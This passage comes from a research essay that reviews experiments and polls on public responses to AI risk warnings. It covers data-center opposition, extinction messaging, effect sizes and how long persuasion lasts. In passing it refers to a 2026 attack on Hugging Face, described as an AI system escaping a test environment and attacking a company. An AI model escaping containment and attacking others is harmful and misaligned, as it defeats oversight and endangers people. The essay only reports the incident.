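If anger does matter, extinction warnings have a disadvantage that better writing may not fix. When a town loses its water to a data center, residents have someone to blame and neighbors to defend. With a warning that everyone might die, it is less clear who is wronging whom, unless the warning names the companies taking the risk.

### Somewhere to direct the effort

People who oppose data centers also have a clear way to act. The lab's article points out that each data center needs a planning application and officials willing to approve it, so opponents know which meeting to attend. The article reports that Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centers after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power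 plant.

The Dutch town of Zeewolde is the article's main example. In 2021, Meta proposed a data center there that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents, farmers and the climate group Extinction Rebellion objected. The council approved the plan in December, but a party that opposed it then won a majority in local elections, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up the plan in July 2022.

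By comparison, the London protest, the largest against AI in Britain up to then, drew about 300 people at its peak. Speakers from PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, warned about existential risk, but Transformer's reporter found that the environment was still one of the subjects people raised most. An organization that was holding demonstrations against data centers the same weekend had also supported the march, so this isn't independent evidence of what motivates the public.

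These cases can't show whether people respond to environmental harm or to the chance of winning a local fight. Zeewolde residents could vote out their council, while a Londoner who fears superintelligence can march past Google DeepMind's office but has no planning application to oppose. This difference may also have affected the trial, if readers found it easier to imagine acting against a data center than against a future AI system. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving half the readers of each argument the same specific task, such as emailing their MP before a particular vote on AI, and giving the other half only a general invitation to get involved.

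The lab also has ties to the climate movement. In its article, the lab urges climate organizers and funders to take up data centers and praises the Climate Emergency Fund for doing so. Its Manifund proposal lists that fund as one of the lab's recent donors. Preregistration and random assignment make it harder for researchers' preferences to shape a result, but they don't prevent researchers from choosing stronger examples for one argument than for another. Repeating the trial with each argument written by people who favor that cause would be a useful check.

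### Making distant harms concrete

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social problems, also recommends concrete examples of real harms to communities, especially marginalized ones. It advises communicators to explain AI's reliance on data and to emphasize the people who design and operate it, so that the public can see how people influence AI.

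The FrameWorks Institute tested part of this approach in a survey described in its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after seeing a definition of it as a process for detecting patterns in large amounts of data. Their understanding improved, and 21 percent said their understanding had changed. Answering the questions twice may account for some of the improvement, and people who understand AI better won't necessarily act.

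FrameWorks' advice can make it harder to warn people about extinction. Before reading the definition, some participants described AI as a sentient, autonomous entity, while others stressed that it depends on human programming and design. Following the advice will reinforce the second view. But many extinction warnings are about systems that stop doing what their designers intended, and readers who have just learned that AI only detects patterns may find that less believable. A writer can avoid most of this conflict by first describing the companies' decisions and then explaining how those decisions could lead to a loss of control.

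Engagious' August 2026 focus groups hint at a way to connect present and future harms. The Hugging Face attack had horrified many participants. It was concrete in the way that FrameWorks and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, and it was also an example of the behavior that worries people who fear extinction. An incident like this may therefore be a more natural introduction to extinction than water use or job losses, because the listener doesn't have to change the subject. However, the groups were small and didn't measure willingness to act.

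### The case for warning about extinction anyway

A subject that interests few people can still produce a campaign's most committed members. Suppose 1,000 people read about data centers and 100 of them sign a petition, while another 1,000 read about extinction and only 20 sign. If two of those 20 then volunteer one evening a week for a year, the extinction warning has also produced 104 evenings of work. MaxDiff would not capture this commitment at all, because someone who would give up a career over extinction and someone who slightly prefers that message to the other three each count as one win. An average of stated willingness would capture little of it.

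Trippenbach and colleagues write that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, though they think its members are unusual in being able to respond to such warnings. ControlAI, a campaign group with a small staff, has used extinction warnings to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians across parties to publicly back AI safety measures. But a legislator who has an hour with an expert is in a very different position from a survey participant who reads a single sentence. Neither example shows how many people heard the same warnings and did nothing, so they don't establish that extinction warnings produce more committed supporters than warnings about other subjects.

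The choice of harm also affects what campaigners can ask for. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court and learned that a planned Google data center would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. The project went ahead after Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water. That was a substantial victory for people worried about drought, but it did not address worries about superintelligence. Fear of job losses leads naturally to calls for retraining programs or unemployment benefits, and fear for children leads to calls for age limits on chatbots. A worldwide halt to developing superintelligence would be a strange response to any of these problems, so its supporters will probably have to explain what they are afraid of.

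Trippenbach and colleagues accept part of this argument. They warn that campaigns about near-term harms could end with parental controls or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without making governments any better able to control AI. They hope instead that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that governments will later apply the same rules to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into environmental policy, but caution that the comparison is not a prediction.

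Their hope is reasonable for testing and audits, because an inspector who can demand access to a model to check how it treats teenagers could also check whether it helps people make weapons. It is less convincing for limits on how powerful AI may become, because a parent who wants safer chatbots has no particular reason to object to a much more capable model that only companies and laboratories use. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people recruited through one harm go on to support policies aimed at another. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read about water use, job losses or extinction, then asking whether they support a narrow remedy, a broad system of testing or a ban on superintelligence.

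The remaining argument for warning about extinction is that if AI could kill everyone, people have an interest in knowing it, whether or not it makes them more likely to sign something. Message tests can't show whether a claim is true. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk only about water would also be concealing their reasons, and an opponent could point this out. The chatbot experiments on distrusted sources suggest that this could do the campaign serious harm. Campaigners could avoid that risk by talking about both extinction and water, especially since extinction headlines didn't reduce concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

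The rankings may not last. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that global security concerns raised the scores of their messages about weapons. In Social Change Lab's trial, participants expressed far more anger about child safety in their written answers during the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. Both studies took place before the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so extinction might not rank last if researchers repeated them now.

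## How large the effects are and who was sampled

Most of the warnings in these studies changed beliefs about AI by 6 to 15 percent of the answer scale, and support for regulation by about 3 percent. The figures come mainly from American volunteers who answered within minutes of reading. The table compares the main studies. "Yes" in the preregistration column means the researchers describe a preregistered plan, and a dash means there may or may not have been one.

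| Study | When and where | Participants | Comparison | Preregistered | What varied | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | March 2020, US | 1,936, national online survey | Definition of AI only | – | Good or bad sentence, images | Support for AI |
| Existential Risk Observatory's news items | From December 2022, US and Netherlands | 500, Prolific | Same people beforehand | – | News item | Chance of extinction |
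| Hoes and Gilardi's headlines | February–June 2024, US and UK | 10,800, Prolific | No headlines | Yes | Extinction, present harms or benefits | Ratings of AI's risks |
| News articles | May 2024, US | 3,036, commercial panel | Definition of AI only | Yes | Risks or benefits | AI's effect on daily life |
| Battiston and colleagues' politicians | October–November 2024, US, Germany and Italy | 11,418 | No statement | – | Politician's forecast and promise | Demand for political intervention |
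| Brodeur and colleagues' texts | 2025, US | 2,142, Prolific | No text | Yes | Good or bad news, scientist or journalist | AI's effect on the environment |
| Silva Luna and colleagues' articles | August 2025, Germany | 862 and 868 | None | Yes | Risk or progress, description of chatbot | Trust in AI |
| Trippenbach and colleagues' messages | October 2025, US | 1,063 | None | – | Type of harm | Most compelling message |
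| Hou and colleagues' packet | Published 2026 | 100, Prolific | Same people beforehand | – | Reading packet | AI's effect on society |
| Social Change Lab's arguments | March 2026, Britain | 3,467 | Other arguments | Yes | Type of harm | Willingness to act |
| Kestin and Soares' talk | March 2026, US | 89, audience members | Same people beforehand | – | Nothing | Chance of extinction |

The studies of headlines, news articles and texts on electricity use deserve the most weight because they were preregistered, had control groups and included nearly 16,000 people in total.

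The news-article experiment was also larger than its companion paper, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, suggests. The 1,330 people in that paper appear to be only the control group, and another 1,706 people read one of the two articles. With groups that large, the 0.21-point rise in support for regulation has a margin of error of about 0.16 points, so the rise is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

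### Effects on a common scale

To compare answers on different scales, divide each change by the distance between the ends of its scale. A seven-point scale has 6 steps from bottom to top, and a scale from −100 to 100 has 200:

$$\frac{0.67}{6}\approx 11\%,\qquad \frac{29.4}{200}\approx 15\%.$$

The table does this for the main results. It gives the size of each change in the direction of the warning.

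| Outcome | Study | Change ÷ range | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | Brodeur and colleagues | 29.4 ÷ 200 | 14.7% |
| AI's effect on jobs, health care and other areas | News articles | 0.80 ÷ 6 | 13.3% |
| Support for developing AI | News articles | 0.67 ÷ 6 | 11.2% |
| AI's effect on society | Hou and colleagues | 0.40 ÷ 4 | 10.0% |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 | 0.28 ÷ 4 | 7.0% |
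| Chance of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory | 6.8 ÷ 100 | 6.8% |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment | Kestin and Soares | 6.4 ÷ 100 | 6.4% |
| AI's effect on humanity | Brodeur and colleagues | 10.5 ÷ 200 | 5.3% |
| Wanting scientists to understand the problems before release | News articles | 0.31 ÷ 6 | 5.2% |
| Support for regulation | News articles | 0.21 ÷ 6 | 3.5% |
| Support for regulation | Brodeur and colleagues | 5.4 ÷ 200 | 2.7% |
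| Support for AI | One-sentence warning | 0.09 ÷ 4 | 2.3% |

The published article repeats some figures, including the 0.67, for two outcomes, so the 0.67 may actually be the result for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

Effects expressed as shares of a scale are only roughly comparable. In their third study, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability to cause catastrophe on both a five-point and a ten-point scale. The same headlines raised answers by 0.25 points on the five-point scale (0.25 ÷ 4, or 6 percent of its range) and by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale (0.31 ÷ 9, or 3 percent). The difference could be due to chance or to the format. Someone who feels slightly more worried can't raise their answer by less than a quarter of the range on the five-point scale, but can raise it by a ninth on the ten-point scale.

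Dividing by the standard deviation instead takes account of how widely people's answers differ. The news-article experiment's p-value for regulation, 0.008, implies a standard error of about 0.079 points. With 1,330 people in the control group and 877 who read about risks, that gives

$$\text{standard deviation}\approx\frac{0.079}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{1330}+\frac{1}{877}}}\approx 1.8,\qquad \text{effect}\approx\frac{0.21}{1.8}\approx 0.12.$$

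Assuming five groups of equal size, the same calculation for the texts on electricity use gives 0.11 standard deviations for regulation and 0.53 for beliefs about the environment. The two experiments' estimates for regulation are therefore close under either method, even though the experiments used different warnings, panels and scales and asked about different kinds of regulation.

### Why beliefs move more than policy views

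In Brodeur and colleagues' study, reading bad news about AI lowered ratings of its effect on the environment by 15 percent of the scale, on humanity by 5 percent and on the reader's own life by 3 percent. People who have just read that AI may use as much electricity as Ireland can answer a question about AI and the environment almost directly from the text, but they have to infer more to answer the other two questions.

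When asked how the text described AI's environmental impact, participants who read the bad news gave average answers below −70. Their own opinions averaged about −21, compared with 8.5 in the control group. Their opinions had moved little more than a third of the way toward the position they thought the text took, so they weren't simply repeating what they had read.

Policy views can move further when the message is about the policy. The good news in the same experiment described how AI could save energy in buildings. It raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, or 8 percent of the scale, compared with a 10 percent improvement in beliefs about AI and the environment. The bad news, which didn't mention heating, lowered support for the subsidy by only 3 percent. The pessimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment promised to protect workers,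 which may likewise help explain why that message increased demand for intervention. A campaigner who wants readers to support a particular law would therefore probably do better to describe the law than to describe only a danger.

Policy views may not always be harder to change than beliefs. If the 0.67-point drop was in support for developing AI, a risk article that proposed no particular policy changed a general view about what society should do almost as much as it changed beliefs. The drop would also be about five times the change that the one-sentence warning produced on similar questions in 2020.

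Part of the difference comes from ceiling effects, which occur when people are already so close to the top of a scale that they can't move much higher. In Brodeur and colleagues' control group, support for regulation averaged 41.7 on the scale from −100 to 100, leaving 58.3 points above it. Beliefs about the environment averaged 8.5, leaving 108.5 points below. As a share of the available room, the changes were

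$$\frac{5.4}{58.3}\approx 9\%,\qquad \frac{29.4}{108.5}\approx 27\%.$$

After adjusting for the ceiling, beliefs moved three times as far as support for regulation, compared with more than five times as far when measured against the whole scale. The ceiling therefore explains less than half of the gap.

### How climate messages compare

For comparison, *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants and found an average effect on attitudes of 0.08 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for policy support than for belief in climate change. The two AI experiments changed views on regulation by 0.11 and 0.12 standard deviations, slightly more than the climate average, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.1.

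The largest single test is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), in which Vlasceanu and colleagues tried eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change seem closer to people's own lives raised belief the most, by 2.3 percent. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6 percent, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. Messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percent.

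The researchers also offered participants a tedious number-searching task that paid for real trees. None of the eleven interventions made people do more of it, and several made them do less. An intervention can therefore change what people believe or post online without getting them to do more work for the cause. Most of the AI studies measured only opinions. Hoes and Gilardi included petition questions among the 19 outcomes in their three studies, but their main article doesn't report the results.

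In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Bernauer and McGrath tested whether support for cutting emissions would rise if the stated reason was new technology and jobs, better health or stronger communities instead of the risks of climate change. Across two experiments with 1,675 people, these reasons didn't reliably increase support either.

Brodeur and colleagues say their results agree with a review by Bergquist and others, which found that interventions increased environmentally friendly behavior by 2 to 12 percentage points. That comparison makes messages look more effective than it should, because the review also covered payments and comparisons with neighbors, which worked best, while education and feedback worked least well. The review also measured behavior, whereas Brodeur and colleagues asked people about their opinions and intentions.

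Beliefs about AI moved much more than beliefs about climate change usually do. The shift of 0.53 standard deviations in beliefs about AI's effect on the environment is closer to a result from the 27-country test of consensus messages, where telling people how many scientists agree raised their estimates of agreement by 0.47. In both cases, the researchers asked about what the message had just described. The messages had much less effect on views about regulating AI (0.11) and worry about climate change (0.05), which were further from their subject.

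Americans may also have had less settled views in 2025 about AI's electricity use than about climate change, which they had argued over for decades. Reading any of Brodeur and colleagues' four texts lowered people's ratings of how informed they were about AI and the environment by roughly 4 to 5 points, which is one sign of this. The texts may have shown them that the subject was more complicated than they had thought. As AI becomes a more familiar political issue, the effects of a single message may shrink toward those found in climate research.

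### Volunteers and the wider public

The level of agreement can depend heavily on who is sampled. Kestin and Soares collected several results on agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. At the Harvard talk in 2026, 93 percent of the audience agreed before Soares had spoken. Some of the difference may come from the dates, but neither the students nor the audience is a representative sample of Americans.

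Opt-in panels can also mislead, even when researchers match them to the census. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared only AI polls that used probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random. In an extreme example he cites, 20 percent of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but 3 percent did when the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

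Experiments are less vulnerable to unrepresentative samples because they compare volunteers with other volunteers. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 experiments that had run on both a probability sample and Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that many of the effects were similar. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) later examined 27 pairs of original studies and replications, and found that different kinds of people mostly responded similarly to the same message. When that is true, an unrepresentative sample does little to distort the estimated effect.

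Brodeur and colleagues' sample may respond to AI warnings differently from the general public. Of the 2,142 people in it, 397 answered a question for those who already paid for an AI chatbot. That is nearly one person in five, probably far more than in the general public at the time, although the researchers call it very few. People who pay for a chatbot may resist a warning because they like the product, or take it more seriously because they know what the product can do. The researchers adjusted for AI use and subscriptions, which makes their estimates more precise but doesn't show how a sample with fewer subscribers would respond.

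A different weakness of the news-article experiment is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the groups started out equal, the rule and similar losses would have removed about a third of the people who were given an article. Those who remained would be more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, and some of the measured effect could come from that difference. If the researchers instead planned a larger control group, the problem is smaller.

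Brodeur and colleagues avoided most of this by removing the fastest 5 percent of participants from every group, including the control group.

Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, probably don't explain the large changes in belief. Mummolo and Peterson told some participants what the researchers expected to find, and offered some of them money to answer accordingly, yet the results hardly changed. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) hinted at the answer they hoped for in 11 standard tasks. The hints typically shifted answers by about 0.13 standard deviations. Most experiments give no such hints, so the usual distortion should be smaller. An effect of 0.53 is well above 0.13, but demand effects could account for much of the 0.11 and 0.12 increases in support for regulation among participants who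 had just read a warning.

The evidence also comes from very few countries. The experiments in the table took place in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and Zhang's test of different sources adds China. None took place in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Polls have covered many more countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries that found a mix of concern and excitement. In a country where people mostly hope that AI will bring better doctors and schools, a warning could be more surprising and change more minds, or people could dismiss it as a rich country's problem, and the American results can't show which would happen.

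### The public in autumn 2026

Most of the experiments predate the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the other events of summer and autumn 2026. Whether their results still hold depends partly on how much opinion has changed since then, and polls conflict on that.

Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the longest series, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. That share has changed little recently.

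| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023. The one-sentence warning and the Existential Risk Observatory's first tests came before the jump, and the three large preregistered experiments came after it. By this measure, the Americans who read headlines and articles in 2024 were about as concerned as Americans in June 2026, though concern kept rising among young adults.

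Pew's latest survey ended before the Hugging Face attack became widely known, so it can't show how people reacted to the attack or to the September warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a better idea, finding that 53 percent of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Roser puts the figure in Quinnipiac's March poll at 55 percent, so months of alarming news had not made people gloomier about AI in their own lives.

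In the September poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 38 percent were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*, published the same month, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence that public concern about the most extreme AI risks was growing. The polls used different questions, so they don't prove that concern has grown since, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes an increase.

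Support for safety rules is now so widespread that a warning could hardly increase it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If a message persuaded one in five of the people who don't yet agree, support would rise by only 2.8 percentage points, compared with 10 points if support had started at 50 percent. A researcher who tested the message in 2026 could wrongly conclude from the smaller rise that the message was weak.

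The Harvard talk shows the same problem on a small scale. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, nearly half of the 27 points it could have risen.

Researchers can avoid the ceiling by asking harder questions. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. A warning could still move many people from the first answer to the second. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll in which 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. In YouGov's September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called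 the risks very serious. Both results leave more room for warnings to raise concern among Republicans. However, some of the remaining doubters may be hard to persuade because they have already heard the warnings many times and rejected them.

The most direct test would be to repeat the May 2024 experiment with the same articles and questions. If answers about AI's impact have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a repeat of the same size could reliably detect a fall in the risk article's effect from 0.80 points to about 0.54. The original effect on answers about regulation was so small that the comparison would usually fail to detect a change even if the effect had disappeared.

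## How long the effects last

None of the main studies of AI warnings appears to have questioned the same people again days or weeks later. Kestin and Soares asked their last questions right after the Harvard talk, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited new people for each experiment. The Existential Risk Observatory said it hadn't investigated how long the effects of its articles and videos lasted, but suggested, based on earlier research, that about half of such an effect tends to persist. It has since repeated its question about possible causes of extinction, but the later surveys track public opinion and can't show whether the original 500 participants stayed worried.

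The guess that half the effect lasts has some support. In a 2018 study of newspaper opinion pieces, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found that the effects fell by about half within ten days and then held steady for up to a month. Other experiments have found that a smaller share lasts.

### What remained of other attempts at persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate change in their views remained. The conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, so a printed warning would probably start with a smaller effect. That effect could also fade at a different rate.

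Much less of the effect lasted in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Chatbots initially moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, and expert human persuaders moved them by 7.3. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the chatbots' effect was down to 1.9 points, about 14 percent of the original. The human persuaders' effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment in the paper, chatbots and professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

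If AI warnings fade at similar rates, little would remain of most effects that researchers have measured. The table applies the highest and lowest chatbot figures to the effects of the article on AI's risks that Americans read in May 2024. Both outcomes are on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect right after reading | If 42% remains | If 14% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about AI's impact | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
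| Support for regulation | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The margin of error for regulation in that experiment was about 0.16 points. Even if the researchers had surveyed every participant again a month later, they would probably have found no significant effect on regulation, whether or not part of the original effect had lasted.

The gap between two groups can shrink because people forget what they read, but also for other reasons. Someone who answers a question about AI a minute after reading about its electricity use has electricity in mind. A month later, the same person may still believe the text but think first of the chatbot that helped with a tax form.

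The measured effect can also shrink because the control group catches up. Suppose people who read a warning average 55 on a 100-point scale of worry and stay there for a month, while the control group hears similar warnings on the news and rises from 50 to 54. The measured effect falls from 5 points to 1, even though the people who read the warning are as worried as before. This would have been a serious problem for an experiment that ran from August to October 2026, because news of the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown would have reached both groups. Researchers can detect the problem by checking whether the control group's answers changed.

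### Science articles and sceptical replies

Follow-up surveys are uncommon in climate research too. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* notes that most studies have recorded only immediate effects, and its own follow-up came after one week. The closest climate evidence on how a warning's effects change over time comes from *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different kinds of media content about climate change and surveyed them in four waves, with 2,898 people still taking part in the fourth.

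Right after reading science coverage, people held more accurate beliefs about climate change and were more supportive of government action. The same was true of Republicans and of people who had rejected the idea that humans are warming the planet. By contrast, consensus messages had no direct effect on support for government action in the 27-country test.

The gains in accuracy and in support for government action both faded over the later waves, and Nyhan and colleagues describe the increase in accuracy as short-lived. The effect of reading the science coverage faded even among people who didn't see a counterargument.

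Counterarguments could also cancel the gains in accuracy. After the science coverage, some participants read more of it, some read articles about the political fight over climate change, and others read opinion pieces that cast doubt on the science. Porter said that after such opinion pieces "the positive effects of science coverage are all but eliminated," according to IDDP's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, a release from the George Washington University institute that funded the research. Because the researchers assigned the opinion pieces at random, they could separate this loss from the loss due to time.

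Articles about the political fight over climate change did not erode the gains. A report that Republicans and Democrats disagree gives readers little reason to think the scientists are wrong, unlike a sceptical column. But by the time of the study, Americans had known the parties' positions for decades. The first articles that tie a new issue to a party could have more influence, because they tell readers something they don't know.

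*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people that shows how much a rebuttal can undo. Telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimates of agreement among scientists by about 20 percentage points. A message disputing the consensus lowered estimates by 9 points when people read it alone. When people read both, the opposing message cancelled the whole gain, although adding the two effects together would have left a gain of about 11 points.

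The rebuttal therefore lowered estimates by about 20 points among people who had just heard about the consensus, more than twice the drop among everyone else. Their estimates had further to fall because they started higher, and the rebuttal disputed the figure that had raised them. In the AI experiments that presented good and bad news together, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two separate effects. A direct attack on a warning's central claim could weaken the warning more than those experiments suggest.

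The same researchers found that they could protect some of the gain by telling people in advance that politically motivated groups would try to mislead them. Psychologists call this inoculation. The researchers couldn't say how long the protection lasted. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* addresses that question. In its first study, participants read an inoculation message about climate change and then saw a misleading petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. Some read the message again on day 10. The paper concludes that boosters aimed at memory make resistance to misinformation last longer, which suggests that forgetting is a large part of why resistance fades.

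### Repeating the message

Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues tested a repeated message outside the laboratory in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), which The Journalist's Resource describes in detail. From July 19 to August 20, 2019, they showed online videos to people in randomly chosen zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and the other near Atlanta. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and an evangelical climate scientist. People in the chosen zip codes saw an average of about seven videos.

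Researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterward, half of them from the targeted areas. The second sample included 540 Republicans, whose answers are in the table.

| Belief | Republicans not shown the videos | Republicans shown the videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | +7 points |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | +10 points |
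| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | +16 points |

If half of these Republicans lived in the targeted areas, each difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, and probably more because the researchers randomized zip codes instead of individuals. The result for harm to future generations is the most convincing of the three. Democrats also moved, by 6 points on whether global warming is real and 9 on whether humans cause it, although most already accepted both.

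These effects are large for advertisements that people saw alongside other content. Some participants had presumably last watched a video days or weeks before the survey, so the effects probably lasted more than a few minutes. But the researchers did not survey people again, so they can't say how long the effects lasted after the advertising stopped. They also can't say how much of the effect came from seeing seven videos instead of one, because nobody was assigned to see only one.

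*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* tracked effects for much longer, measuring opinions 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after the launch of advertisements about climate change. Across those dates, one set of advertisements multiplied the odds of an accurate belief about the speed of climate change by about 2.25, and another multiplied the odds of supporting investment in green energy by about 3.5. For example, multiplying the odds by 3.5 would raise support from 50 to 78 percent. A third set had no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to a badly worded question.

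An effect that large after more than seven months would be remarkable, but there are reasons to doubt it. These were quasi-experiments, which give less assurance than full random assignment that the groups were alike at the start. The researchers also counted the days from the launch of the advertisements rather than from when a participant last saw one.

Longer programs have also had some lasting effects. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* reports on a six-week, in-person course for Dutch university students. Compared with a control group, the students became more emotionally engaged with climate change, more confident that people could achieve something together, and more convinced that change can start from the bottom up. These three gains remained three months later, but a fourth did not. Immediately after the course, students also signed more petitions,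 lobbied politicians more and organized more campaigns, though the researchers acknowledge that this increase may have been temporary. Six weeks of meetings with climate organizers is very different from reading an article, and students who enroll in such a course are probably unusually receptive.

*Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* found a smaller change in behavior. People who received moral arguments for climate action reported civic or political actions at a 34 percent higher rate than the control group. They recorded at least one action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group, and looking up information counted as an action. Participants received the appeals throughout the study, so it shows that an effect can continue while the messages do, but not whether it lasts after they stop.

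A simple calculation shows what repetition can achieve if effects fade. Suppose each message raises concern by *e* points, and a share *r* of the effect survives until the next message arrives. After many messages, the total effect approaches

$$e+re+r^2e+r^3e+\cdots=\frac{e}{1-r}.$$

If a campaign sends one message a month, each message raises concern by 10 points, and 40 percent of the effect survives each month, the total effect is 10 points after the first message, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. It never exceeds 16.7. If the campaign stops near that limit, about 7 points remain after a month and fewer than 3 after two. In this example, repetition mostly keeps the effect from disappearing and adds fairly little to its size.

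The calculation is probably generous, since it assumes the tenth message works as well as the first. In an experiment with partisan news, Matthew Levendusky found that a second exposure moved people further, but by less than the first.

Repetition can also make claims against a warning more convincing. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that seeing a sceptical claim one extra time made it seem truer, even in samples where at least 90 percent of people accepted that humans are changing the climate. A familiar claim is easier to take in, and people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A journalist who repeats a claim to rebut it may therefore make it somewhat more convincing.

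### Would warnings about AI last longer?

Two differences between AI and climate change should help warnings about AI last. First, many people have thought less about AI, so they have fewer objections ready and less of a settled opinion to return to. Second, they are less likely to hear an established party view afterward. A Republican who reads a persuasive article on climate change will probably soon hear the party's usual view again from friends or on television. Party views on AI are less established, since ideology predicts very little of how Americans rate AI scientists.

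The same lack of settled opinion makes people easier to talk out of a warning. Someone worried by one article may stop worrying within weeks after reading another. Rebuttals are also easy to find and often honest, because AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction.

That makes inoculation harder to use. A campaigner can accurately warn readers that some organizations have tried to mislead them about the climate consensus, but it would be unfair to say this about every AI researcher who doubts that AI will cause human extinction. A better approach would be to present the strongest objection and answer it, as Kestin and Soares did in their public conversation. They could have run one more survey to test whether this makes people's new estimates last longer.

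Events may matter more than articles or rebuttals. When an AI system escapes a test environment and attacks a company, people hear part of the warning again, with better evidence and without any effort by campaigners. Such events may be one reason the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and hasn't fallen since. If concern faded as quickly as the effect of one chatbot conversation, it would have dropped within months unless something kept renewing it.

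However, incidents don't reinforce every belief. About as many Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in September 2026 as in March, despite the summer's alarming news. People may judge AI's effect on their own lives mostly by using it. In the German experiment where people read about AI's risks and then talked to a helpful chatbot, their greater fear of AI hardly affected their trust in the chatbot. People who use a helpful chatbot every day keep getting a little more evidence against what they were warned about, at least if the warning was that AI is unreliable.

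Using AI is a poor test of some warnings. A translator who loses clients to AI has direct confirmation of a warning about jobs, but a warning about extinction concerns systems that may not exist yet. A year of useful answers from a chatbot may reassure people, even though it is weak evidence about what those systems will do.

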